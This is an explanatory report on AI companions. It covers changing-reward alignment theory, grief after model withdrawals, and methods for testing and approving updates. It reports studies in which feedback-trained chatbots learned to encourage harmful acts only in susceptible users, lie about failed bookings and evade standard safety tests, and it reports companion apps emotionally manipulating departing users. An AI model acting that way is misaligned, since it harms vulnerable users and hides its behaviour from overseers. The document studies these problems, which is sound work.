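In ordinary reinforcement learning, a fixed reward function scores everything the AI does. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let the reward function change over time, and let the AI's own actions change it. They write θ for a person's state of mind, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. In simplified form, let R(θ, a) be the score that a person in state θ gives to action a. Over H steps, a developer could add up the scores in at least three ways:

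- **Initial preferences:** the sum of R(θ₀, aₜ), where the person as they were at the start scores every action
- **Current preferences:** the sum of R(θₜ, aₜ), where the person scores each action as they are at that moment
- **Final preferences:** the sum of R(θ_H, aₜ), where the person as they are at the end scores every action

The choice matters in the case of Dana, the invented user who gradually stopped seeing her friend Priya. Suppose the companion gives her one piece of advice about Priya each week, and that Dana would score it like this:

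| Weekly advice | Dana as she was at the start | Dana after her wishes have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Encourages her to see Priya | +1 | −1 |
| Flatters her and agrees that Priya isn't worth the effort | −2 | +3 |

Suppose also that one week of flattery changes her wishes, and that they stay changed while it continues. Encouragement leaves them as they were. After twelve weeks, the totals are:

| Whose preferences count | Encouraging companion | Flattering companion |
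|---|---|---|
| Initial | 12 × 1 = 12 | 12 × (−2) = −24 |
| Current | 12 × 1 = 12 | −2 + (11 × 3) = 31 |
| Final | 12 × 1 = 12 | 12 × 3 = 36 |

The flattering companion loses by Dana's initial preferences and wins by the other two. If a researcher asked her in week 12 whether she would rather have had the other companion, she would say no whichever one she had. She would be comparing 12 with −24 if she had the encouraging companion, and 36 with −12 if she had the flattering one. Her approval would be sincere either way, so the researcher couldn't tell from it which companion served her better.

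A thumbs-up reflects a preference between the user's current and final preferences, because the user gives it almost immediately, but after the reply has had a chance to affect them.

Planning only one or two weeks ahead would help in this example. By Dana's current preferences, flattery is behind after one week (−2 to 1) and two weeks (1 to 2), and ahead only after three (4 to 3). But Carroll and colleagues show that a short horizon can also make things worse. Clickbait gets a click today but loses the reader's trust later, so a system that looks only one step ahead will choose it.

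The case for counting Dana's initial preferences is weaker if Priya had been belittling her for years. The same numbers could then describe a companion that helped Dana leave a bad friendship, against her wishes at first but to her later relief. Carroll and colleagues point out that changing the story can reverse our judgement even though the mathematics stays the same. Serving initial preferences can also keep a person stuck, because a companion will keep encouraging unhealthy patterns of thought if the person endorsed them at the start.

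The paper compares eight ways of scoring and finds that each one either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious. The most cautious rule allows an action only if the person would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing in every state of mind they could reach. If staying out of the matter scores 0, both kinds of advice fail because each gets a negative score from one version of Dana, so the companion would have to say nothing about Priya. Kanwal and Tran criticise the rule for this reason in *Constructive Alignment* (2026), and argue that some influence on people's preferences is unavoidable.

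Real users' wishes probably change much less abruptly than Dana's. In the three-week trial of flattering AI described earlier, participants' preference for human advice weakened only slightly. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 439 chatbot users twice and found that those who used chatbots more intensively at first were more socially engaged with them later. Use may increase the desire for more use, but the same pattern would appear if the heavier users had always had a stronger desire for a companion. One Reddit user quoted in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) described such a change: "Out of loneliness, you begin accepting it."

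### Models that learned whom to manipulate

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of training in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They had Llama-3-8B, a small and now old model, talk to simulated users. In most settings, a copy of the same model supplied the users' positive or negative ratings. The researchers trained the chatbot on those ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the process.

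In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as use drugs, and gave high ratings to replies that encouraged it. The chatbot had already had ordinary safety training, but within a few rounds it was encouraging users to do what they had described.

The researchers then made only 2% of the users respond this way, while the rest preferred sound advice. The model learned to recognise the 2% from their descriptions and encouraged only them. A safety test with typical users could easily miss this, because a random sample of 100 would include only about two susceptible users. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original.

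The researchers tried two safeguards:

- **Adding safety examples.** Even when these made up as much as 75% of the training data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. They did improve the model's scores on standard safety tests, which could make it look safer than it was. Replay worked much better in the retraining studies described earlier, but there the new training was mostly harmless. Here it directly rewarded harm.
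- **Filtering conversations.** A second model removed conversations it judged harmful before training. This helped in some settings. In another, a travel assistant trained without the filter learned to lie about failed bookings. One trained with the filter did not learn to lie, but learned to talk users out of their trips instead.

No real people took part, and the researchers designed the 2% to reward harmful replies. The experiment shows what training can do if some users reward such replies, but not how many real users do.

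Later evidence from real users points in the same direction but is less dramatic. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained versions of Meta's general assistant to earn more heart reactions, while continuing to reward helpfulness and safety. They then compared the versions in live use, with about a million prompts each:

| Weight on hearts | Heart reactions | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
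|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Safety scores also fell by a similar amount in both trained versions. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, the uses closest to an AI companion. The model learned to say goodbye because people often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, and with the highest weight it sometimes said goodbye repeatedly.

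Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, had used a different signal on Chai, a companion platform. They trained a second model to predict engagement and used it to reject the chatbot's less engaging replies. Average conversations became up to 70% longer, and user retention rose by more than 30%. Training for hearts had instead produced goodbyes, but neither signal measures whether users are better off.

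Only about one reply in a thousand receives a heart, so a few enthusiastic reactions change the model for everyone. Han and colleagues did not check whether the model treated vulnerable users differently. Their results show that training on reactions can reduce safety in a real product, but not that it leads to targeted manipulation.

### Possible replacements for instant ratings

One option is to ask users later, once they know how things turned out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested this with shopping advice. They trained one model on immediate ratings and another on ratings given after the evaluator had seen a simulated outcome. In both cases another AI model supplied the ratings. Then 200 people used one model or the other to choose a product with a required feature, and rated it before and after learning whether they had got that feature:

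| Model trained on | Rating at once (out of 5) | Rating in hindsight | Regretted the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Ratings after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost identical despite a large difference in quality. But hindsight worked because the shoppers' requirements stayed the same. Someone who needed an 8K television still needed one after making a purchase. By week 12, Dana may no longer want to see Priya, in which case she would give the flattering companion a good rating in hindsight too.

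A developer could measure something outside the chat instead, such as how often users see their friends. That would be slow, and somebody would still have to decide how much contact is good for each user. Retention would be a worse measure, because users who can't stop using the companion would count as successes.

Expert judgement did better than user ratings in the GPT-4o case, since some testers sensed a problem that the user trial missed. Experts who rate training data are also harder to exploit, because the model usually has no information about their individual weaknesses. But Han and colleagues object that experts' priorities may differ from those of ordinary users. Experts can also miss gradual harm if they see only one reply at a time, and clinicians often disagree about what makes a good reply.

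Written principles can forbid flattery even when users reward it. But OpenAI's Model Spec, its public rules for model behavior, already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the update in April 2025. OpenAI concluded that it needs strong tests to back up its stated goals.

General principles may also be too vague. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They generated 32 replies to each of 360 prompts that invited the AI to take over a user's judgement. Choosing the replies that the preference model scored highest made little difference to how often the AI took over. Their automated grader was inconsistent, so they could have missed a small effect.

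Developers who write principles for a companion must also decide how far it should follow each user's preferences. According to Tom's Guide, the October 2026 version of the Model Spec lists human autonomy among its values and drops most detailed rules on style, so that tone can adapt to each person. If a companion's months of agreement have strengthened a user's preference for being agreed with, it is unclear which tone would respect that user's autonomy.

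Another approach is to rely on what users want on reflection. Kanwal and Tran propose limits on how an AI may change a person, one of which is that the person should not end up wishing things had gone differently. Taken alone, this limit has the same flaw as final preferences, and Dana's flattering companion would satisfy it. They therefore add other limits, including on manipulation and on conflict between a person's short-term wants and deeper values. They sketch the mathematics but do not test it, and a companion would have to infer those deeper values from what the user writes.

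Users could also state their wishes in advance. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who tells her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food and later tells it to ignore that instruction. Enforcing the first request protects her from temptation, but it also stops her from changing her mind.

### Is it paternalistic to override what users want now?

An adult who enjoys an agreeable companion, and understands what it is, could reasonably object if a developer decided they should want something else. Sharma and colleagues warn that an AI can disempower users by replacing their values with its own, even if the intention is good. The experiment by Williams and colleagues adds to this concern, because a manipulative model made to write out its reasoning usually justified harmful replies as being for the user's own good.

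The objection applies much more strongly to ignoring a user's request than to refusing to train on ratings. If Dana asks her companion not to give advice about her friends, it can comply without being trained on ratings. Such training pushes the model towards anything that raises approval, including effects nobody asked for, and changes the model for people who never rated anything. A developer who decides against it takes no choice away from Dana.

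Developers can still learn from ratings without rewarding the model for them. A cluster of thumbs-down ratings may reveal a fault that staff should investigate. They would need to read the conversations, though, because users also tend to dislike justified refusals.

The developer still has to choose how the companion behaves by default, and a frank companion influences people too. Letting users choose among several personalities reduces the problem, though someone may choose the flattering one because months of flattery have taught them to prefer it. Sharma and colleagues make an exception for acute crises, where immediate safety should come before autonomy.

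Dana is not in crisis, so a lighter response would do. In week 12, her companion could mention that Dana was once keen to have Priya over for dinner and ask whether she still wants to see her. If Dana says no, the companion should drop the subject, even though its earlier replies may have contributed to her answer.

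## What do users lose when a companion is changed?

Some users grieve when a company changes or withdraws their companion, and they describe the loss much as they would a breakup or a death. Most of the evidence comes from online posts, which can't show how common this grief is or how long it lasts. The grief is a real drawback of updating a companion for safety, but leaving the safeguards alone would not prevent it, because companies also change and close companions for business reasons.

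### Posts before and after two large changes

In February 2023 Replika abruptly removed erotic role-play, after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about risks to minors. Adult subscribers in other countries lost it too, and some felt their partner had rejected them. In August 2025 OpenAI moved ChatGPT users from GPT-4o to GPT-5, which was reportedly colder and less flattering.

Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues studied both changes in a paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*. They compared Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each one, 54,861 posts in all. Harvard Gazette's *Chatbot attachment issues* gives these results:

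| | Replika, 2023 | ChatGPT, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Negative posts, before → after | 13% → 38% | 20% → 33% |
| Posts about losing the companion that also mentioned mental health | About 20% | About 15% |

Users of both products wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else".

These figures are shares of posts, not of users, and upset people probably post more. If upset Replika users posted three times as often as everyone else after the change, they could have written 38% of the posts while making up only 17% of users. The mental-health figures count words such as "depressed" and "can't cope", not diagnoses. Many people turn to companions because they are already lonely or distressed, so some of those words would probably have appeared without the change.

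Reddit users also choose to be there, and they are more likely than most to be heavy users. De Freitas expects average users to react in the same direction but less strongly, though these data can't test that prediction.

The larger rise on the Replika forum fits the app's focus on intimate relationships. But Replika's users also had no warning, while OpenAI had advertised GPT-5 in advance. Two events are too few to separate the effect of notice from the effect of what people lost.

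### Thirty changes compared

*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 disruptive changes on 19 platforms, mostly dedicated companions, between February 2023 and May 2026. Safety or outside rules were a reason for 15, business circumstances for 11 and product development for 5 (one change had two reasons). Companies gave adequate notice of only 10 changes and offered practical help, such as a way to export conversations, for only 8.

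For 19 of the changes, the researchers analysed 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments, from 90 days before each change to 14 days after. They used forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa to allow for wider trends. Expressions of anxiety, stress and suicidal thoughts rose as soon as a change took effect, and language about grief became more emotionally charged. Users' reactions tended to be worse when the change removed something that sustained the relationship, such as a particular model or kind of conversation, and when the company offered no practical help.

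The average applies to controversial changes, not ordinary updates, because Do and colleagues included a change only if users had visibly objected or it had cut off access altogether. The suicide measure may also be too high, because it relies on word patterns learned partly from a forum for suicidal people. Users often write about their companion's "death", and the software could misclassify some of that as suicidal language.

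### When the business fails

The companion app Soulmate shut down in September 2023, and its users had only a week left with their companions, as Al-Sibai reported in *Lonely Redditors Heartbroken When AI "Soulmate" App Suddenly Shuts Down*. Jaime Banks, who studies human-machine relationships at Syracuse University, surveyed users around the time of the closure. Most of the 58 whose answers Banks analysed found it a complicated loss, and they often called it a literal or metaphorical death. Some reported anxiety and trouble sleeping, according to Nguyen and colleagues.

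How users coped depended partly on what they believed the companion was, according to the summary of Banks's work in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026). Users who thought of it as a portable personality tried to rebuild it on another service, while those who thought it existed only in the app grieved a permanent death. The survey shows the range of reactions but not how common each was among all Soulmate users.

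Character.AI is a much larger case, with about 12 million monthly users who spend an average of two hours a day on it, and its outcome is still uncertain. The company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 while losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*. The winning bidder, a new company called Smirks and Pangs, offered $24.7 million in cash plus other consideration, for a total of about $32 million. Disney is separately buying a licence to some of the technology for $20 million. A Delaware court is due to consider the sales on 7 and 8 December, according to Infobae's *Character.AI será vendida en una subasta por quiebra* (2026).

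Character.AI's buyer plans to keep the service running, and adults will keep their accounts, but the accounts of users under 18 will not transfer, according to Engadget's *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand*. The new owner would control the app and the models and could change either. It would also receive the risk scores Character.AI assigned to users it flagged, according to IBTimes UK's *Bankrupt Character.AI Plans to Auction Off Children's Chats About Suicide and Self-Harm*.

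State attorneys general object that the contract doesn't require the buyer to honour existing privacy commitments or deletion requests. A promise never to alter a companion might be just as hard to enforce against a new owner. Static alignment would therefore protect users only from changes the developer makes for safety, and only while the developer stays in business.

### OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o twice

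OpenAI reversed its first removal of GPT-4o, in August 2025, because some paying users said they needed more time to adjust and preferred its warmth. OpenAI (2026) announced the final retirement on 29 January and carried it out on 13 February, which gave users 15 days' notice. By then, only 0.1% of users were choosing GPT-4o each day, but that is still 100,000 people for every 100 million users.

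OpenAI justified the timing of GPT-4o's removal partly by pointing to GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which it had given more personality and controls for warmth. But it retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Anyone who had moved to GPT-5.1 when GPT-4o was removed had to move again 26 days later.

GPT-4o remained available to developers through OpenAI's API, which lets other software use the company's models. Fortune (2026) reported that some users were setting up their own versions through the API. Those versions would probably lack some of the safeguards that ChatGPT adds around a model, so withdrawing an old model from the main product may leave its most determined users with less protection.

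Restoring a model may also make it harder for users to accept its loss. In *"Death" of a Chatbot*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026) read about 800 posts from five Reddit communities. Users who thought a change was reversible kept trying to undo it, for example by feeding old conversations to a new model. One user who could not stop called it an addiction. Users who saw the loss as final were more likely to reflect on it and move on. If believing that a loss is reversible makes it harder to move on, a company that withdraws a companion, restores it and withdraws it again could prolong the distress it wants to relieve. But people who are better at accepting a loss may also be quicker to see it as final.

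### When the update is meant to protect the user

Dana, the invented user from earlier sections, can't sleep without a nightly chat and has stopped answering her friend Priya. An update that makes her companion less willing to go along with this could help her in the long run. But it may also hurt the users it is meant to protect more than anyone else. If the companion becomes less warm overnight, Dana may lose her main source of comfort before she has repaired the friendship.

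The collection by Do and colleagues suggests that this problem is common. Of the 15 changes made for safety or to comply with rules, at least 11 removed or substantially restricted something that supported the relationship. (Some of these rules concerned copyright or app stores, not users' safety.) Five changes narrowed what users could say, request or role-play. All five were made for safety or compliance, and none came with adequate notice.

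Keeping the old version available avoids the sudden loss but also keeps the version's faults. Those who stay with it are unlikely to be a random sample of users. With GPT-4o, they would have included many who valued its warmth, which was hard to separate from the flattery described earlier. A model that is acceptable for the average user could therefore be a poor choice for the few who keep using it.

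A company could instead keep the familiar model and update only the safeguards around it. OpenAI did something similar when it began sending some sensitive ChatGPT conversations to a different model. Some users complained that this interrupted established conversations and took them away from the model they preferred. The switch came when they were most likely to be upset. A guard model that has the usual companion rewrite an unsafe reply might be less disruptive, but it would work only if the companion could write a better one.

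None of these studies can show whether a safety update does more good than harm. Users who lose a companion notice at once and may post about it, but a user with a delusion may never notice that the new model has stopped encouraging it. The Reddit studies also stop after 14 or 30 days, while a benefit such as renewed contact with friends could take months to appear. The distress is a good reason to plan an update carefully, but it would justify leaving a dangerous fault in place only if the fault did less harm than the distress.

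### Ways to soften a change

Advance notice is the only one of the four main options with a controlled test behind it, and the test was small.

| Option | Example | Evidence that it helps | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | 15 days for GPT-4o, a week for Soulmate | One randomised experiment | Users may spend the time dreading the end |
| Gradual change | Character.AI limited under-18s to two hours of chat a day before removing open-ended chat | No comparison with a sudden change | Users may not know what is happening |
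| Access to an older version | The return of GPT-4o in 2025 | Only indirect | Keeps the old faults |
| Help with ending use | Exported conversations, a planned farewell | Only indirect | The company may lose a customer |

In *No Time to Say Goodbye*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) had 26 people talk to an AI companion that then either ended the interaction suddenly or warned them first. The warning reduced their sense of loss (p = 0.011), and especially their sadness. The benefit looked larger among people who felt more attached (1.55 standard deviations, compared with 0.81), but with so few participants that difference could easily be chance. People who met the companion in an experiment also had much less to lose than someone who has talked to one for a year.

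Advance notice has not been enough to prevent distress. Soulmate's users had a week's notice, and many still grieved. Character.AI announced its restrictions on minors and phased them in during late 2025, but Poonsiriwong and colleagues report that some users called the experience "absolute hell". Those users might have felt worse without the warning, but this can't be tested because there was no comparable group without one.

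The evidence on older versions and help with leaving is indirect because Do and colleagues combined access to old models, exported chats, refunds, farewells and mental-health resources into one yes-or-no category. Changes with none of these had worse responses, but we can't tell from this which kind of help made the difference. Companies that offer help may also handle everything else better. OpenAI gives some customers time to adapt by letting Enterprise and Edu workspaces turn on selected older models for a limited period, according to its *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*.

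Two large Chinese chatbots dropped their companion features on 15 July 2026, when China's new rules on emotional dependence took effect. Alibaba's Qwen shut its companions down immediately, while ByteDance's Doubao gave users three months to move theirs to a sister app, Sixth Tone reports. These two groups of users could provide a better comparison, though Doubao's users doubted that the transferred characters would be the same.

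Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that users who had ended the relationship themselves felt more closure, perhaps because they were more ready to leave. They also sketched companions meant to make an ending easier. One is a cloud with a limited lifespan that users know about from the start, and another helps people practise social skills they can use elsewhere. No one has tried these designs with users.

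Many existing apps discourage users from leaving. In a working paper by De Freitas and colleagues, companion apps often answered a goodbye with emotional manipulation, and users were sometimes up to 14 times as active afterwards, according to Harvard Gazette's *'I exist solely for you, remember?'* (2025). An operator that wanted to prepare users for a shutdown could start by removing those replies.

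### Would smaller, more frequent updates hurt less?

No study has compared changing a companion all at once with making the same total change in several steps. Which is harder on users depends on how distress grows with the size of a change, and on whether every update does some harm regardless of its size.

Take a change of 12 units in a companion's warmth, and let *c* be the distress that any update causes just by making the companion seem unreliable. The units are invented:

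| How distress grows | One update of 12 units | Twelve updates of 1 unit |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to size | 12 + *c* | 12 + 12*c* |
| With the square of size | 144 + *c* | 12 + 12*c* |

Splitting the update never helps if distress is proportional to the size of the change, but if large changes are disproportionately distressing, it helps as long as *c* is below 12. Users may also not notice changes below a certain size, in which case small updates would cause almost no distress.

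Some evidence suggests that *c* is not zero. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), an analysis of a Reddit community for people with AI partners, found complaints that a companion's personality drifted even when its model version had not changed. This left users constantly unsure whether the companion would stay the same. These complaints made up about 22% of the discussions of models, but the published percentages are consistent with a sample of only 63 posts. Some of the drift may have been ordinary variation between replies.

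De Freitas's work on attachment gives a theoretical reason for the same concern. An abrupt update can make a companion an inconsistent source of comfort, which may make users anxious, according to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions*. This is a reason to avoid sudden large changes, but small weekly changes could make a companion inconsistent too. De Freitas recommends that companies minimise updates that alter a model's warmth. They could still fix most faults often, but not those caused by the warmth itself.

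The collection by Do and colleagues can't settle the matter, because it mostly leaves out updates that nobody complained about. An operator could get better evidence by randomly assigning consenting users to receive the same change either at once or over several months. It would have to tell both groups about the change in advance. Otherwise the gradual version might look better only because its users never found out.

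## How should updates be tested, approved and regulated?

A companion that stays the same is easier to live with and easier to study. If a developer leaves one version in place for two years, researchers can follow its users for a year and publish their findings while people still use it. This is the best argument for static alignment, but it holds only if someone runs such studies. A developer that updates its companion needs a rule for approving new versions. The obvious rule is to check that each version is about as safe as the last, but this allows safety to decline a little with each update. China and California now require operators to assess major updates, but neither requires them to measure how a companion affects people over months.

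### The case for a fixed version

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) explain in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) historically approved only "locked" algorithms, which do not change after approval. A certificate for a locked product describes what people will use, and a researcher who finds a harm knows which version caused it. Parents and regulators can also compare two companions more easily if neither is changing. Feng and colleagues add that manufacturers have sometimes altered medical products to make comparison harder for competitors, or to sell a supposedly improved version.

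But researchers may not study a version for long even if it stays fixed. Kirk and colleagues used Llama 3.1, whose weights anyone can download and keep, but their trial lasted only four weeks. Long trials are expensive, and participants drop out. Keeping a version fixed during a study also leaves users exposed to any fault the developer already knows about. Medical researchers deal with this by agreeing in advance when to stop a trial early, and a long study of a companion would need a similar rule.

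### Models change faster than researchers can measure harm

Suppose a research team spends 18 months on a study: three recruiting participants, twelve following them, and three analysing and publishing the results. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025 and removed it from ChatGPT the following March. If the team had started on release day, its findings would have appeared more than a year after users lost the model.

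A trial of a few weeks could finish before a typical version is retired, but Ibrahim and colleagues tested flattery in GPT-4o, which ChatGPT no longer offers.

Their result still matters because they tested a style of reply, and a newer model can flatter people too. Studying features such as warmth or memory is probably the best way to deal with the timing problem. A developer could measure how warm each new version is and use the existing trials to estimate that version's effect on attachment. The estimate might be wrong for a more capable model with a longer memory, so someone would have to check it by occasionally repeating a short trial.

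An operator could also offer a long-term version of its companion that keeps the same model and personality for a year and receives only urgent safety fixes. Users who dislike changes would probably welcome it, and researchers could follow a stable group. However, the people who chose it would differ from other users, so comparing the two groups would not show what effects the companion had.

### Trials, field studies and simulations

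Mitchell and colleagues compare three ways of studying long-term effects:

| Design | What it can show | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | Whether a feature, such as flattery, causes a change in users | People drop out, may act differently when observed, and usually take part for only a few weeks |
| Field study | How large numbers of people use chatbots in their own lives | Other events may explain the results, and companies hold most of the data |
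| Simulation | Harms that might develop over a long time, without exposing anyone | Conversations become less realistic, simulated users can be stereotypes, and harms missing from the training data won't appear |

In Dana's case, a simulation before release might have shown that the companion made it easier to avoid a friend like Priya. Chat logs could show how many users stop mentioning someone they used to see, but only a randomised comparison could show that the companion caused this.

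An operator can get much of the benefit of both a trial and a field study by randomising the release. It could ask users for permission, give a random half of those who agree the new version, and leave the rest on the old one for six months. Everyone would chat as much or as little as they liked. Users would also answer a short monthly questionnaire about loneliness and time spent with friends, since Mitchell and colleagues warn that a user who doesn't mention a problem may still have it. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend dynamic consent, in which people can revisit their agreement as a study goes on. Researchers would have to follow up with people who stopped using the companion, because some may have left after coming to harm.

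The main drawback is that both versions have to stay the same for six months, so an operator that normally makes changes every week would have to save them up and release them together.

### How many users would a test need?

Suppose a developer wants to show that a new version causes a serious harm in fewer than 1 in 10,000 user-months, where a user-month is one person using the companion for one month. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, the chance of seeing no cases in *n* user-months would be 0.9999^*n*. The developer needs that chance to be no more than 5%:

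n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999) ≈ 30,000

About 30,000 user-months with no cases would rule out a rate of one case per 10,000 user-months or higher, with 95% confidence. If one case occurred, about 47,000 user-months would be needed.

This is very little data for a large operator. Character.AI, with about 12 million monthly users, accumulates 30,000 user-months in under two hours. But two hours of data can't reveal a harm that takes ten months to develop, and adding users doesn't shorten that wait. Following 2,500 people for a year also gives 30,000 user-months and could reveal such a harm. However, only 2,500 of those user-months cover the twelfth month, enough to rule out a rate of about 1 in 830 for that month.

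The test also sets a modest standard. With 12 million users, a harm rate just below 1 in 10,000 would pass but could still mean nearly 1,200 people harmed every month.

The calculation assumes that the harm never happens without the companion, which is rarely true. Suppose that 1 user in 1,000 would have a mental health crisis in a given month anyway, and that the new version adds another 1 in 10,000. The operator would need about 1.6 million user-months on each version, with users assigned at random, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would also have to find out which users had a crisis, and many would not report it.

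### How small losses add up

Every safety test makes mistakes, and more updates mean more chances for one. If a harmful update has a 5% chance of wrongly passing, and a developer proposes twelve harmful updates in a year, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95^12 ≈ 46%

Presumably, most developers' updates won't all be harmful. If only two of the twelve are, the chance that at least one harmful update passes is about 10%. Reducing that chance to 5% when all twelve are harmful would mean giving each only about a 0.4% chance of wrongly passing. That would take roughly twice as much test data to keep good updates passing as often as before.

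Safety can decline over several updates even if the test is perfectly accurate. Developers usually allow a small margin because no test can prove that two versions are exactly as safe. If each update may score one point lower than the last, safety can fall ten points over ten updates without any of them failing the test. This gradual decline is update creep. Statisticians who study drug trials call the same problem *bio-creep*, which can occur when each new drug only has to be not much worse than the last one.

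Feng and colleagues simulated this problem for software that makes medical diagnoses. Their rule looks strict, since an acceptable update must improve either sensitivity or specificity and worsen the other by no more than 5 percentage points. For a companion's guard model, sensitivity would mean catching unsafe conversations, and specificity would mean leaving safe ones alone.

In one simulation, each proposed update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, with the measure that fell alternating from one update to the next. Each update therefore met the rule when compared with the version before it. But every pair of updates lowered both measures by 1.25 points, so 20 approved updates would lower each by 12.5 points. Comparing each update only with the latest approved version consistently led to this gradual decline, known as bio-creep.

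### Which earlier version should a new one match?

A common remedy for gradual decline is a fixed baseline, which means comparing every update with the first version instead of the previous one. If the test allows a one-point drop, ten updates could then lose one point in total instead of ten. This stops a companion from becoming much worse than it was at release, but it doesn't protect later improvements.

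Suppose the first version scores 80 for safety, each update may be one point worse than the version it must match, and the test is perfectly accurate. The developer then proposes five updates in turn:

| Proposed update's score | Compared with the latest approved version | Compared with the first version | Compared with every approved version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | Approve | Approve | Approve |
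| 84 | Approve | Approve | Approve |
| 83 | Approve | Approve | Reject |
| 82 | Approve | Approve | Reject |
| 79 | Reject | Approve | Reject |
| **Version in use at the end** | **82** | **79** | **84** |

With a fixed baseline, users lose the whole improvement and end up slightly worse off than at the start. Feng and colleagues found the same weakness when they simulated updates that improved for a while and then alternately got worse and better. The fixed baseline was the worst policy, performing much like a policy that approved every update. Comparing updates with the latest version had failed in the earlier simulation, but here it gave the best average performance because its tests were less strict.

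The policies that controlled bio-creep in both cases compared each update with every version approved so far and limited mistakes with an error budget. One policy allowed an average of no more than 0.2 bad approvals in a window of about 15 rounds of testing. With one proposal per round, each could have roughly a 1.3% chance of being wrongly approved. Old tests drop out of the window, which frees up their share of the budget. Without a window, the budget would run out and the developer could make almost no further updates. A second policy gave back some of the budget whenever a new version proved better than the best one so far. In the simulations, neither policy greatly reduced the number of good updates approved.

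A companion's developer could copy this if it kept the old versions working and ran all of them on the same new conversations. The conversations must be new because a developer who has seen a test can tune an update to pass it. The measures should not include users' ratings, which made the flattering GPT-4o update look good.

The method has not been tried on companions, and some of its assumptions fit them badly. Feng and colleagues studied software judged by the accuracy of its predictions, not by its effects on patients. They also assumed that the kinds of patients stay much the same over time. The follow-up paper *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes that the earlier guarantee fails if the data shift, and looks for approval methods that can handle such shifts. A companion's data will almost certainly shift, because new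 people join and existing relationships change.

### When to restore the old version

Testing before release will miss some faults, so the operator also needs a rule for restoring an earlier version. The policies above don't include one because Feng and colleagues assumed companies wouldn't want to approve an older model again. But companion operators sometimes do, as when OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o within days of an update in April 2025.

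*Sequential monitoring* means checking results repeatedly as they arrive, using a threshold adjusted for the number of checks. An operator who checks the accumulating data ten times, using the usual 5% threshold each time, has about a 19% chance of at least one false alarm. Using a threshold of about 1% at each check brings the overall chance back to 5%.

Suppose the operator first releases an update to 100,000 users, and a group that size normally makes ten serious complaints a week. The operator decides in advance to restore the old version if any week brings 20 or more. If complaints arrive independently, the rule would work like this:

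| Average complaints per week with the update | Chance of a rollback within 3 weeks | Chance within 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (no change) | 1% | 4% |
| 12 | 6% | 23% |
| 20 | 90% | Over 99% |

The rule quickly detects an update that doubles complaints, but usually misses one that raises them by a fifth. A running total would help detect the smaller increase. Over 12 weeks, the operator would expect 120 complaints if the update had no effect, and 144 if it raised them by a fifth. Chance alone would produce 144 or more only about 2% of the time.

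Choosing the threshold beforehand prevents staff from explaining away a week of bad results after announcing a popular new feature. It also helps to name the person who can order a rollback. Urgent fixes can follow the same rule, except that the operator releases them immediately and does the full comparison afterwards.

Dana would never trigger this rule, because she is happy with her companion. To catch a case like hers, the operator would have to monitor something other than complaints, such as whether the new version encourages users to keep up with friends as often as the old one did. Changes in the users themselves would take longer to appear.

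A rollback changes the companion for users again and brings back the old version's faults. It also leaves in place whatever the faulty version added to the companion's stored memory of a user. If that includes a note that Dana is better off without Priya, the old version will read the note in the next conversation.

### What current rules require

Of the rules below, China's come closest to requiring operators to monitor dependence. Only China's rules and California's newer law require a review of updates to companions in particular.

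| Rule | Whom it covers | Long-term dependence | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| US FDA change control plans | Users of medical software | No specific duty | The regulator agrees in advance which changes the company may make and how it will test them |
| EU AI Act, monitoring after sale | Users of high-risk systems | General monitoring of performance | New assessment after a substantial, unplanned change |
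| China's interim measures, in force since July 2026 | Users of any age | Operators must warn users who show signs of it | Safety assessment for new features and major changes |
| California's SB 243, in force since January 2026 | Users of any age, with extra duties for known minors until 2027 | None, but yearly counts of crisis referrals from July 2027 | None |
| California's Adam's Law, mostly from July 2027 | Under-18s | Operators must try to stop companions from encouraging reliance | Risk assessment before each substantial change, and sometimes an audit |
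| New York's Article 47, in force since November 2025 | Users of any age | None | None |
| New York's Article 48, from January 2027 | Under-18s | Bans features such as flattery and encouraging isolation | Bans features instead of reviewing versions |

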